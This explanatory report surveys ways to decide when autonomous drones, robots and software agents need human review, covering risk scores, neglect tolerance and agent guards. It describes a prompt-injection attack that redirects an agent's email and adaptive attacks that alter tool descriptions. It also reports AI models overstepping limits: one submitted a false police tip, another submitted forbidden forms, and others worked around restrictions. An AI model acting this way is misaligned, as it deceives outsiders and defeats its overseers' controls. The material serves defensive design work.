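Sahoo recognises that an enemy could exploit the score, and calls this "denial-of-governance". The enemy needs to degrade only one measure to make the drones restrict themselves. It could even lead the commander to wipe accurate beliefs by faking evidence that a good sensor is compromised. Sahoo suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random within approved ranges. This would probably also make the drones harder for their own commander to predict.

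An enemy could also do harm while the score stayed high. The belief measure compares the drones' beliefs with the operator's, so it would show no difference if false data deceived both. Because the score measures control, it could stay high even if a commander in full control sent the drones to the wrong place.

Taking the minimum is reasonable when a failure on any one measure could be disastrous and all the measures are reliable. But a review clock would often set the score by itself, as it did for Robot A under the worst-single-value rule. With a maximum interval of 30 minutes, freshness falls to 0.50 just before each 15-minute checkpoint, and the drones would be restricted for the last three minutes before each one. The maximum would have to exceed 75 minutes to keep them at the normal level throughout. Sahoo already has a simpler safeguard, a hard limit under which a drone that misses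 a checkpoint may take only reversible actions until someone confirms its state.

### How risk grows between reviews

Freshness falls in a straight line from 1 to 0. A simple model gives a better idea of what the line should look like. Suppose that faults which only a human review would catch arrive at random, at a constant rate λ. Divide the time since the last review, t, into n short intervals. The chance of a fault in any one of them is about λt/n, so the chance of no fault in all n is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−λt), and therefore

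probability of an undetected fault = 1 − e^(−λt)

With 0.1 faults per hour and two hours since the last review, the probability of at least one fault is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. The next table compares this with Sahoo's straight line, flipped so that 1 is worst, for a maximum interval of two hours.

| Time since review | Probability of an undetected fault | 1 − freshness | Average time a fault has been running |
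|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 5% | 0.25 | 0.7 minutes |
| 1 hour | 10% | 0.50 | 3 minutes |
| 2 hours | 18% | 1 | 11 minutes |
| 8 hours | 55% | 1 | 150 minutes |

Over the first two hours, the probability also rises in close to a straight line, so Sahoo's shape is a fair approximation. The scale is more of a problem, because the straight line reaches its worst value when the probability is only 18% and so can't reflect the later tripling of that probability.

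An operator could use the model to choose the maximum interval. If a 5% chance of an undetected fault is tolerable, the limit is −ln(0.95)/0.1 hours, or 31 minutes. If enemy interference tripled the fault rate, the limit would fall to about 10 minutes. Sahoo allows for a higher fault rate only indirectly, by adding checkpoints once another measure has dropped.

The last column of the table suggests that even a straight line can be too lenient. Waiting two hours instead of one roughly doubles the chance of a fault but nearly quadruples the average time a fault has been running, counting zero when there is no fault. If harm builds up while a fault continues, as when an agent corrupts a database one record at a time, later minutes of the wait should count for more than earlier ones.

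All of this depends on the rate λ, which somebody would have to estimate from a record of faults. The rate is also unlikely to be constant, since a drone over a defended river is in more danger than one returning to base.

### Neglect tolerance

Human-robot interaction researchers have measured something close to this curve. They use the term neglect tolerance for how a robot's performance falls while its operator attends to something else. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, suggest that each robot has a characteristic curve for each kind of task, and that the curve gets steeper as the task gets harder. Neglect time is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable minimum.

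In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) measured such curves with 40 students who guided simulated robots through mazes. Each time a student finished with a robot, the system locked them out of it for a set period, during which they steered a second robot or did two-digit sums. Performance was how fast the robot approached its goal, as a share of the fastest possible speed.

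The result depended heavily on how the students gave instructions. After 30 seconds of neglect, robots that followed a list of waypoints were still performing at about 40% of capacity. Robots that needed a joystick, or a fresh instruction at each junction, were at or near zero. Eight more people drove a real robot through a condemned building, with Tetris as the distraction. With waypoints, the robot again lost less performance when neglected, but its peak performance was lower than with junction-by-junction instructions, largely because its estimate of its own position was often wrong.

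Crandall and colleagues also used the curves to estimate how many identical, independent robots one person can manage:

number of robots = 1 + neglect time / interaction time

By this formula, an operator who oversees 40 robotaxis and spends one minute on each intervention needs every car to run alone acceptably for 39 minutes. The formula gives an upper limit on the number of cars, since two may need help at once. False alarms also take up the operator's time, and *Validating extended neglect tolerance model for human robot interactions* (Mohan, Wijesoma and colleagues, 2011) includes them in a version of the model for humanoid soccer robots.

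In another test, the curves from 13 people predicted fairly well how quickly 24 others would complete a task with three robots. The predictions were too pessimistic in complex mazes with the more demanding control scheme, because people spread the robots out and then ignored any that had no goal nearby. Even so, the predictions ranked the teams in almost the right order.

A designer including time since review in a risk score could replace the arbitrary maximum interval with a measured neglect time. Each combination of machine and job would need its own measurement; *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)* (2020), a review of the field, notes that the rate of decline varies between machines. *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) proposes a live measure called Human Dependence, which combines the expected decline under neglect with how much the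 robot would gain from attention. A supervisor using this measure would attend to the robot they can help most, even if they have left another alone for longer.

But these experiments measured performance, which can fall without any increase in danger. Olsen and Goodrich describe a simple robot that drives in a straight line until it meets an obstacle and then waits. While waiting, it achieves nothing but is probably at its safest. They also point out that a designer can lengthen the neglect time just by making the robot slower.

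### When leaving a swarm alone helps

Robot swarms are a possible exception to the rule that neglect makes things worse. In *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012), 21 people directed 40 simulated robots in a search for targets. Each robot received the commanded direction with a slight error and corrected it by averaging with its neighbours, so the swarm needed time to settle after every command.

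Some runs had a ten-second delay in each direction between operator and swarm. With the delay, people gave fewer commands (about 18, compared with 28 without it), and the swarm held together better. Walker and colleagues take this as support for "neglect benevolence", the idea that leaving a swarm alone for a while can help. But people also found fewer targets with the delay (16.7 compared with 19.9), so the swarm's better cohesion didn't improve the mission's results. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014) provide stronger support in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, where they prove that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and give an algorithm for finding the best moment to intervene.

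Neglect here means sending no commands, and a supervisor can inspect a swarm without sending any. Neglect benevolence is therefore no reason to let the review clock run longer, but it might be a reason to limit Sahoo's test commands, which could disturb a swarm that is still settling.

### Approvals that age

A review may also produce an approval, and approvals go out of date. In *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems*, Haklidir (2026) proposes a score for cases where a person agrees to a job and one robot passes it to another. The score is a weighted sum of four signals: how irreversible the action is, how old the consent is, how many times the job was handed over, and how vague the original words were. Age is the elapsed time divided by a maximum validity period, the same form that a wireless controller in the first section uses for stale network data.

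In Haklidir's example, a patient agrees to "daily care", and three hours later a bedside robot, third in the chain, is about to give them oral medication. The consent is valid for at most eight hours, so its age scores 3/8 = 0.375. Irreversibility has a weight of 0.4 and scores 0.6, which adds 0.24 to the total. The other three signals have a weight of 0.2 each, so age adds 0.075, the handovers 0.12 and the vague wording 0.06:

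0.24 + 0.075 + 0.12 + 0.06 = 0.495

This is above the threshold of 0.45, so the robot has to ask again. With fresh consent, the total would have been 0.42, rising past the threshold after 72 minutes. Moving a pillow, after a shorter chain and with clearer consent, scores 0.215 at three hours, so the robot goes ahead.

Because the score is a weighted sum, a good value on one signal can offset a bad value on another. The pillow would score only 0.34 even if the consent was eight hours old and had expired, so the system must check expiry separately. An irreversible action under fresh, clear and direct consent would score 0.40 and also pass. Haklidir therefore requires a person to approve every irreversible action again, whatever the score. The weights and threshold are illustrative, and Haklidir leaves their calibration to later work.

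Age is also an incomplete measure of whether an approval still holds. A patient may change their mind five minutes after consenting, when the consent is still very recent, and Haklidir's system doesn't yet handle withdrawal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where a permission may be valid for a task's first step but not its fiftieth. A fast agent could take fifty steps in a few minutes, so the system should probably count the actions since approval as well as the time.

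### What counts as a review

Every clock in this section resets fully when a person reviews the machine, however careless the review. Sahoo requires the operator to confirm their understanding of a summary at each checkpoint, but the formula uses only the time of the confirmation. Similarly, the International Electrotechnical Commission's draft standard *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026) covers an alarm that sounds on a ship's bridge unless the officer on watch resets it every 3, 6 or 12 minutes. The officer can reset it with a single action, which is good evidence that they are awake but not that they have looked at the sea.

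It can also be unclear when a review took place. Zhou distinguishes remote robot operators who monitor camera feeds continuously from those who respond to alerts. An operator who answers an alert leaves a record of which robot they looked at. An operator monitoring forty feeds may not have looked at a particular robot for an hour, but a clock that treated the whole shift as one review would stay at zero.

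Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggests that routine approvals can provide little protection. Claude Code is a coding agent that can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use it and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, and people with more at stake might do better. In real use, people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge.

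The fault model can show how far such a review should turn back the clock. After two hours, the probability of an undetected fault is 18%. Suppose a reviewer who catches 90% of faults looks and finds nothing. The probability that a fault remains is

(0.18 × 0.10) / (0.18 × 0.10 + 0.82) = 0.02

which corresponds to a perfect review about 13 minutes ago. For a reviewer who catches 13.6%, the result is 0.16, which corresponds to an hour and three quarters. The cursory review should therefore take only 15 minutes off the two-hour clock. The catch rate for dangerous commands may not apply to drones, but the calculation works for any rate that an operator can measure.

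More frequent reviews can lower the catch rate, even though they are an obvious remedy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that constant requests tire people and lead them to grant broad permissions to stop the requests. Haklidir expects repeated requests for consent to have the same effect.

Other papers propose monitoring the reviewer. *Making Agents More Consistent* (2026) records how long each reviewer takes to decide, how often they reject something and how often they open the supporting evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) lists warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complex. None of these signs is conclusive, because an experienced reviewer also gets faster. An operator could measure more directly what share of faults reviewers catch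 by planting harmless ones, as Anthropic did, although each would take some of the attention that reviewers need for real faults.

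## Software agents: deciding which actions need a human

A guard is a program that sits between a software agent and whatever the agent controls. It receives each proposed action before it runs, and can allow it, hold it or refuse it. Most software actions can wait a few seconds for this check, unlike a robot's emergency stop. People who approve one request after another soon approve almost all of them, so the guard should ask for human approval rarely, and only for the actions that need it.

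### A guard for a mobile phone network

*Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* describes a guard called PRGA for a mobile network whose settings an AI planner can change. The planner might propose putting a cell to sleep to save energy, or giving more capacity to a "slice", a share of the network reserved for one service. PRGA gives each proposal the hand-weighted score from the first section:

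risk = 0.3 × risk class + 0.3 × staleness + 0.2 × conflict + 0.2 × contention

Each type of action has a fixed risk class of 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. Staleness is the age of the network data behind the proposal, divided by the maximum age, which is 30 seconds for energy saving and 10 seconds for slices. Conflict measures the overlap with other active commands, and contention is how busy the affected resources are. In the energy-saving version, a proposal that scores 0.30 or less can go ahead, one that scores 0.80 or more fails, and anything in between needs more evidence. The designers also set these thresholds by hand.

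Here are two proposals with no conflict and idle resources:

| Proposal | From risk class | From staleness | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconfigure a cell's radio, fresh data | 0.24 | 0 | 0.24 | Below the threshold |
| Reduce a cell's power, data 30 seconds old | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.36 | Needs more evidence |

The power reduction scores higher than the radio change, even though it is in the lowest risk class and the radio change is in the highest. Thirty seconds of age adds 0.30 to the score, while moving from the lowest risk class to the highest adds only 0.18. This is partly reasonable, because a normally harmless command can do damage if the network has changed since the planner checked it. Real resources are also seldom idle, and the radio change would cross the threshold once average utilisation exceeded 30%. But when utilisation is low, the score alone would let a fresh, high-risk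 command through.

PRGA applies many checks regardless of the score. It refuses a proposal if the data is older than the maximum age, if the deadline is too close, or if the action is reversible but comes without a valid way to undo it. Other conditions require it to collect evidence from separate verifier programs. These include a conflict with another command and a difference of more than 0.15 between the planner's own risk estimate and PRGA's. The latter check makes it harder for a planner to get a command through by understating the risk. Every verifier must approve, and a single veto blocks the proposal. If some verifiers are undecided and none objects, a person decides. In the energy-saving simulation, this happened in 5% of decision periods.

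Just before release, PRGA also checks whether anybody has changed the same settings since the approval, which the approval's age alone would not reveal.

The most important check for the radio change uses a cautious upper bound on how often similar actions turned out to be unsafe, which the designers estimated from simulated outcomes. PRGA lets an action through without further evidence only if this bound is at most 20% for the lowest risk class, 10% for the middle one and 5% for the highest. A second version of the system, which rations the collection of evidence, doesn't use the hand-weighted score. In that version, the bound excluded the entire highest class.

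To find out how much the weights matter, the researchers replaced them with random ones and varied the thresholds. PRGA wrongly approved a median of 0.7% of proposals, and 2.4% at the 95th percentile, below the cap of 5%. An operator who chose poor weights would therefore probably not cause a disaster, likely because the other checks stop many of the proposals that should not be approved.

A simpler rule did better than PRGA at saving energy in the same simulation, scoring 3.86 compared with 3.15, and both took unsafe actions in 0.97% of periods. The rule refuses an action when the busiest affected cell is above a load limit, which is lower for riskier types of action. On the slice task, the rule's best-performing setting hardly ever acted, so neither result is a strong argument for a four-part score.

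### Learning the normal steps from a log

PRGA does not measure plan deviation, partly because a planner that reacts to traffic has no fixed plan. Many office tasks have a usual order of steps, even if nobody has written it down. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) works out that order for purchasing from a multinational company's records. The records cover 251,734 purchases and about 1.6 million steps of 42 kinds, such as creating an order, recording a delivery and clearing an invoice.

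Pal and Bhattacharya define a state by the latest step, the type of item, whether the invoice must match a delivery, the value of the purchase, and whether a person or a system acted. This gives 668 states. For each one, they count what happened next and calculate the entropy, which the rover and robot health scores also used:

H = −(sum of p × log₂ p over the possible next steps)

The entropy H is 0 bits if a state always leads to the same next step, and 1 bit if two next steps are equally likely. In the log, 99% of purchase requisitions lead directly to a purchase order, so H is close to zero there. After a change of approval on one kind of high-value order, H is 3.07 bits, about the same as for eight equally likely next steps.

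The gate sends a decision to a human if the state has occurred fewer than 50 times, its entropy is above a limit, or its value score is above 0.6. The value score is logarithmic, so if the most expensive state averaged 1 million, a score of 0.6 would correspond to only about 4,000.

The gate was fitted on the earliest 80% of cases and tested on the rest with a simple simulated agent, which chose the most common next step unless the gate called a human. The human was assumed to be always right.

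| Entropy limit | Human decisions per case | Agent's steps that matched the record | Cases with no mismatch | Cases with no mismatch and no human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 bits | 3.02 | 68.4% | 55.6% | 3.3% |
| 2.0 bits | 2.26 | 63.7% | 49.6% | 16.1% |
| 2.25 bits | 1.90 | 61.5% | 45.2% | 23.1% |

Raising the limit from 1.5 to 2.25 bits saves about one human decision per case but lowers the share of correct cases by about ten percentage points. Some steps can happen in either order, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error. A language model that read the documents might also choose much better than a table of past frequencies. The figures are most useful for showing how the operator's workload changes with the limit.

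Counting only steps can underestimate that workload. Across the full log, a limit of 1.5 bits lets the agent handle 53.3% of steps, but only 7.1% of purchases are completed without a human. At 2.0 bits, the shares are 72.2% and 49.6%. The increase comes from a few frequently visited states, such as recording a delivery. In the test data, 33 states with an entropy between 1.5 and 2.0 bits accounted for 13.4% of decisions, but 69.1% of cases passed through at least one of them. An operator choosing a threshold should therefore count interrupted cases as well as interrupted steps.

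The gate has a large gap as a measure of plan deviation because it depends on the agent's state, not on the agent's next action. It finds states where normal behaviour can't be determined. If an agent decided to delete an order at a point where people almost always record a delivery, the gate would not flag the deletion, because the state is common and predictable.

A designer could fill the gap by also scoring the proposed step, using −log₂ p for that step alone. A step that people take 64% of the time would score 0.6 bits, and one they take 1% of the time would score 6.6. Pal and Bhattacharya do something similar when they audit the log, counting rare combinations of state and action, but they don't use these counts in the gate. About 12.5% of steps belonged to combinations with fewer than 1,000 examples, compared with 4.6% for states alone.

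### An either/or gate compared with a sum

The gate works like the worst-single-value rule from the first section. It measures each signal against its own limit, so a common state cannot offset a large payment. A weighted sum can hide a single extreme value. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores an agent's action from 0 to 100 as a weighted average over many dimensions. Under its sample thresholds, actions scoring below 30 are approved automatically and those scoring 60 or more go to a human. If an action has ten equally weighted dimensions, and nine score 0.1 while the tenth scores the maximum of 1, the total is 19 and the action is approved automatically.

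Satta Chiris and Mishra address this by reporting how unevenly the risk is spread. Their concentration figure is 200 times the standard deviation of the dimension scores. It is 54 in this example, and it would be 0 if every dimension scored 0.19. They recommend a targeted review when the average is low but the variance is high. Operators have to add this rule themselves, because the sample thresholds use only the average.

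Like Sahoo's minimum, an either/or gate accumulates false alarms from every signal and passes actions that nearly fail several tests. With an entropy limit of 2.0 bits, for example, a purchase with 55 past examples, 1.9 bits of entropy and a value score of 0.58 passes all three tests, though a sum would probably have flagged it.

The value trigger is the most questionable because it escalates every large purchase, even routine ones. Value should matter more when the agent is likely to be wrong, which suggests multiplying value by the probability of error.

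### Turning a raw score into a probability

In *CASEL*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) multiply the probability that an action is wrong by the harm it would do. The product is meaningful only if the probability is calibrated. An agent's raw score might come from a model's stated confidence or from disagreement between repeated answers.

CASEL converts the raw score with isotonic regression. The method takes past actions whose outcomes are known, sorts them by raw score, and fits the closest set of failure rates that never falls as the score rises. Where the observed rates go the wrong way, it pools the neighbouring groups. With invented numbers:

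| Raw score | Actions | Failures | Observed rate | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100 | 2 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 8 | 8% | 7% |
| 0.6 | 100 | 6 | 6% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |

The two middle groups are out of order, so the method combines them, which gives 14 failures in 200 actions, or 7%. A raw score of 0.8 corresponds to a 20% chance of failure.

In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, calibration reduced the average gap between stated probabilities and observed failure rates by 94.5%. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the predictions, fell by only 9.3%. The smaller drop is expected, because isotonic regression can correct the scale of the raw scores but cannot fix their order when a harmless action scores higher than a dangerous one. Without calibration, 8.2% of tasks would have had a serious failure instead of 7.0%.

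Calibration needs a lot of labelled outcomes. Each run of the simulation used 40,000 actions, and a company with a new agent will have far fewer with known results. Calibration can also go out of date when the agent or its work changes. The PRGA researchers checked their statistical bounds on fresh simulated data, and in one group of 100 actions, 16% were unsafe although the upper bound was 13%. Chance could easily explain the difference, but it's hard to tell from only 100 actions.

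### The expected cost of acting and of asking

CASEL has six possible responses to a proposed action: run it, verify it with another program, try it in a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system), ask the user to clarify the request, ask a person to approve it, or decline. It chooses among the main ones by expected cost:

cost = share of errors that remain × probability of failure × consequence + cost of the check

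Zhang and colleagues assume that 42% of errors remain after verification, 15% after a sandbox trial and 4% after human approval. With their standard cost weights, the checks cost about 0.020, 0.033 and 0.054, on a scale where 1 is the worst consequence. The next table applies these values to three actions that each have a 20% chance of being wrong.

| Action | Consequence | Run it | Verify | Sandbox | Ask a person |
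|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search a database | 0.05 | **0.010** | 0.024 | – | – |
| Edit a record that has a backup | 0.40 | 0.080 | 0.054 | **0.045** | – |
| Send a payment | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.096 | – | **0.061** |

Running the payment gives a loss of 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.180. Asking a person gives a lower loss, 0.04 × 0.180 + 0.054 = 0.061, so the system asks. The dashes mark options that CASEL does not allow in the simulation. For example, a sandbox cannot help with a payment that has already gone out, and people are asked to approve only irreversible actions with serious consequences.

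The same formula gives the thresholds, once someone has decided what a person's time is worth compared with a wrong payment. For this payment, running it is cheapest when the probability of failure is below about 4%, and verifying it is cheapest between about 4% and 10%. Above that, the system should ask a person.

The result depends heavily on how good the reviewer is. In Anthropic's test of routine approvals, described in the last section, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. If the reviewer missed 86.4% of errors, the expected loss from asking about the payment would be 0.864 × 0.180 + 0.054 = 0.209. That is more than the expected loss from running it without asking, and verification would be the best choice.

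Zhang and colleagues compared several rules on simulated tasks of 20 actions each. All but the first rule had the same computing budget and set of checks.

| What the rule uses | Tasks with a serious failure | Actions sent to a person | Tasks with no failure at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 32.8% | 0% | 29.5% |
| Probability only | 14.8% | 6.9% | 48.8% |
| Consequence only | 4.4% | 13.8% | 43.5% |
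| Probability × consequence | 5.8% | 12.6% | 46.3% |
| CASEL's expected cost | 7.0% | 8.7% | 47.0% |

Any rule that includes the consequence of an action prevents far more serious failures than one that uses probability alone. Ranking actions by the product of probability and consequence gives slightly fewer serious failures than CASEL, but it sends about 2.5 actions per task to a person, compared with 1.7 for CASEL. If reviewers get worse with every request, CASEL could be the better choice. The simulation can't test this because it assumes that every approval is equally careful.

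Knowing which actions can be undone mattered more than the exact formula. When the researchers removed the sandbox and approval options, leaving only verification, serious failures rose to 15.5%.

Another variant gave each task a total risk budget and required a check on any action that would exceed what was left. This raised serious failures from 7.0% to 11.8% with the same amount of computing. Once a task had used up its budget, the system used checks on harmless late actions, which left fewer for dangerous ones elsewhere.

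To prevent some mistakes, an agent should ask the user a question rather than ask for approval. In a separate test, 10% of actions came from requests that left out something important, so the agent could carry out an action perfectly and still do the wrong thing. Verification and sandboxing didn't help with these errors, and approval caught half. Letting CASEL ask users what they meant reduced serious failures from 18.5% to 8.4% at the same cost.

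All these percentages depend on assumed values. Halving the estimated probabilities raised CASEL's serious failures to 16.6%, and halving the effectiveness of every check raised them to 21.0%. A firm guarantee also requires a lot of data. Zhang and colleagues tested a method for certifying that the average loss from unchecked actions stays below a chosen limit. With 40,000 records, the lowest limit it could certify was 0.014, although the true loss was 0.0035. With 160,000 records, the lowest limit was about 0.009.

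### Separate limits that loosen

A guard can keep a separate limit for each signal instead of combining them. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) does this to protect agents against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to process a price quote and email one recipient, but hidden text in the quote tells the agent to also send it to an outside "auditor".

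RATION has hard rules and softer limits. Before the task starts, a language model extracts hard rules from the user's request, such as the permitted recipient or a maximum payment. A list of permitted tools comes from past tasks of the same kind. Conventional software then blocks any action that breaks a rule. The softer limits cover the total number of actions, the number that change data or contact somebody outside, and the amount of text the model processes. Du and colleagues set each limit at the 95th percentile of past normal runs. With three such limits, between 5% and 15% of normal runs would cross at least one, depending on how strongly the three quantities are correlated.

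When an agent crosses a softer limit, RATION holds the action and tells the agent to reconsider. It then multiplies that limit by 1.5 so that it doesn't interrupt again straight away. After three interventions, a limit of 20 outside actions would have risen to 67.5, about 3.4 times its starting value, possibly without anyone having looked at the task. Du and colleagues mention that an interactive system could ask the user at this point instead.

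Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, argue for the opposite policy, in which automatic controls may only tighten, because an attacker who can cause a limit to loosen will do so. They have not yet tested this design experimentally. Under a strict version, long, legitimate tasks would also hit the same limit repeatedly until the system stopped them. A reasonable compromise might be to let the limit rise once automatically and require a person to approve any further increase.

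The test results suggest that most of the protection comes from the hard rules. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of open-ended tasks, attacks succeeded in 53.7% of runs without protection. Rules from the user's request cut this to 9.1%, the list of permitted tools then cut it to 5.9%, and the softer limits cut it further to 1.4%. But the softer limits also reduced the share of attacked tasks that the agent completed, from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecoms tasks of another benchmark, DTap, they left the attack rate unchanged at 6.4%. Setting the softer limits at the 80th percentile or at the highest past value changed the attack rate by less than half a percentage point in both tests.

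Attackers who knew how RATION worked succeeded more often. Two automated methods had success rates of 12.0% and 15.7% on the telecoms tasks. Most of these attacks altered the descriptions of the agent's tools, which RATION treated as trustworthy. Restoring the original descriptions before each run reduced both rates to 1.2%.

Du and colleagues also tested something closer to an ordinary accident by giving agents a web address that returned a "not found" error. Without protection, the agents did something unsafe in 83.3% of runs, such as probing other addresses without being asked, but with RATION they never did. The test may have been small, since every reported rate for this error is a multiple of one twelfth.

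### How risky deployed agents' actions are

Most of these results come from simulations and benchmarks, where dangerous actions are common by design. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes real traffic. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are actions that customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface, mostly in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's model Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Anthropic then grouped similar actions and averaged the ratings within each group.

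| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Planting hidden code that leaks access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest actions were tests rather than real work. It found that 73% of actions seemed to have a human involved in some way and that only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The second figure is useful to a designer because CASEL's simulation assumed that 14% were irreversible. If 0.8% is about right, a guard that sent every irreversible action to a person would send about 8 actions in 1,000, which even a busy reviewer might manage with some care.

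Anthropic could not link customers' actions into whole tasks, so a harmful sequence of small steps would look like a set of harmless ones. Any score that rates one action at a time has this weakness. Averaging over a group can also hide a single dangerous action. The rater was itself a model from the same family as the models running the agents, and staff had limited means of checking its ratings because privacy rules prevented them from reading the data.

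People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, probably because people don't want to approve hundreds of steps. In Claude Code, experienced users let the agent run without approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. The agent stopped to ask a question more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions are an easy way to bring in a human, but they only help when the agent detects that it might be wrong.

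### The false police tip

In October 2026, Anthropic reported several cases in which its models had taken unintended actions on real websites. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, describes the best-known one. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in and submitted the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a killing.

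The police later found the tip in their records, marked as spam and never forwarded to investigators. According to *Μοντέλο της Anthropic εκτροχιάστηκε και υπέβαλε ψευδή πληροφορία για ανεξιχνίαστη δολοφονία*, on the Greek news site reporter.gr, Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it.

Nobody has run this section's guards on the incident, but it is possible to work out roughly how each signal would have behaved:

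| Signal | Likely reading | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Stale data or conflicting commands | The page had just loaded and no other agent was using it | No |
| Money at stake | None | No |
| Number of actions | One short form | Probably not |
| Rare state | Rare as "police tip page", common as "web form" | Depends on the definition |
| Probability × consequence | High only if the guard recognises what the form is for | Depends on the rating |
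| Irreversible action affecting an outsider | The model had no way to withdraw the tip | Yes |

The fifth row shows how much the decision can depend on a single rating. CASEL starts from a fixed severity for each tool and adjusts it for the scope of the action. A browser uses the same click to submit a search and to submit a murder tip. If the guard gave the click a consequence of 0.1, even a 30% chance of error would produce an expected loss of only 0.03, and the standard costs would let the action run. With a consequence of 0.6 and the same chance of error, the expected loss would be 0.18 and the guard would ask a person. The problem would have been easier to detect with a monitor that read the text, because the model claimed to remember seeing somebody near the scene.

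Hard rules help only in the cases they cover. reporter.gr writes that Anthropic told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything with destructive consequences. The instructions did not expressly forbid submitting forms. The model submitted one with the name and contact fields blank, so it arguably followed the rule about personal data but broke the spirit of the list.

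Anthropic had live monitoring by September. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for models that aggressively probe or try to escape a test environment, or that unexpectedly get access to the internet. When it finds one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The police tip fits none of these descriptions, because the model was supposed to be online and used the page much as any visitor would.

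Plan deviation would have been more useful in another case that the Los Angeles Times mentions, in which a model was supposed to stop before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them anyway. Counting extra steps would have given a deviation of only one, but a rule that flagged any submission would have caught it.

Most of the cases in Anthropic's report were instead what the company calls "persistence", in which the model could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction rather than stopping. This resembles the "not found" test in *RATION*. A guard could look for persistence directly by counting how many new approaches an agent tries after a refusal or an error.

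A human check before every form submission would probably have stopped the false tip, but the 0.8% figure for irreversible actions doesn't show how much reviewing that would take here. Submitting forms could be a large share of the work in a test that consists of using random web pages, and a person approving hundreds of them might well have let this one through. Running the test on copies of the pages would have been more practical. A limit on the time since the last human review would have done more than any score to shorten the 72-day delay, provided that the reviewer read what the model had sent. Anthropic told the police that it had stopped the automated testing process responsible, and reporter.gr writes that the company now has tools that detect and block this kind of behaviour automatically.

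## Robots after certification: fixed limits first, composite score last

A robot can behave differently after passing its safety tests because its software has changed, its sensors have aged, or its building has new furniture and people. Tord Eide and Einar Holt of Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous machines, propose a way to keep checking a robot after certification. Their scheme includes a composite risk score but gives it less power than any other trigger.

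Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, start by separating what a robot can do from what it is allowed to do. Independent assessors score the robot from 0 to 1,000 on eight abilities, such as understanding its surroundings and recognising when to refuse a request. The site operator then authorises one robot to do one type of task at one site. In their example, a meal-delivery robot for a care home has a weighted average of 857 but scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the minimum of 750, so it gets a conditional result regardless of its average.

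To earn more autonomy, the robot must work at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. This is a weak test because, if interventions occur at random, a robot that needs them at twice the allowed rate still has a 41% chance of passing. Eide and Holt describe their numbers as unvalidated proposals.

### Distance from a certified region

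*ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026) extends this to the robot's working life by treating compliance as a distance. The assessors certify a region of acceptable states, and the distance is measured from the robot's current state to the nearest point in that region, so it is zero when the robot is inside.

Suppose a robot is certified for speeds up to 1 m/s and loads up to 10 kg. At 1.3 m/s with 14 kg, it exceeds the speed limit by 30% and the load limit by 40%, so its distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. At 1.3 m/s with a permitted load, the distance is 0.3, whether the robot is carrying 10 kg or nothing. Only the excess counts, so a light load can't offset excessive speed as it could in a weighted sum.

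The distance still depends on normalisation (here, dividing by the limits), and Eide and Holt leave the choice of method open. They also concede that nobody can yet compute the whole distance as one number, so an operator would have to track substitute measurements of changes in the AI model, the robot's abilities, its performance at work, and its environment.

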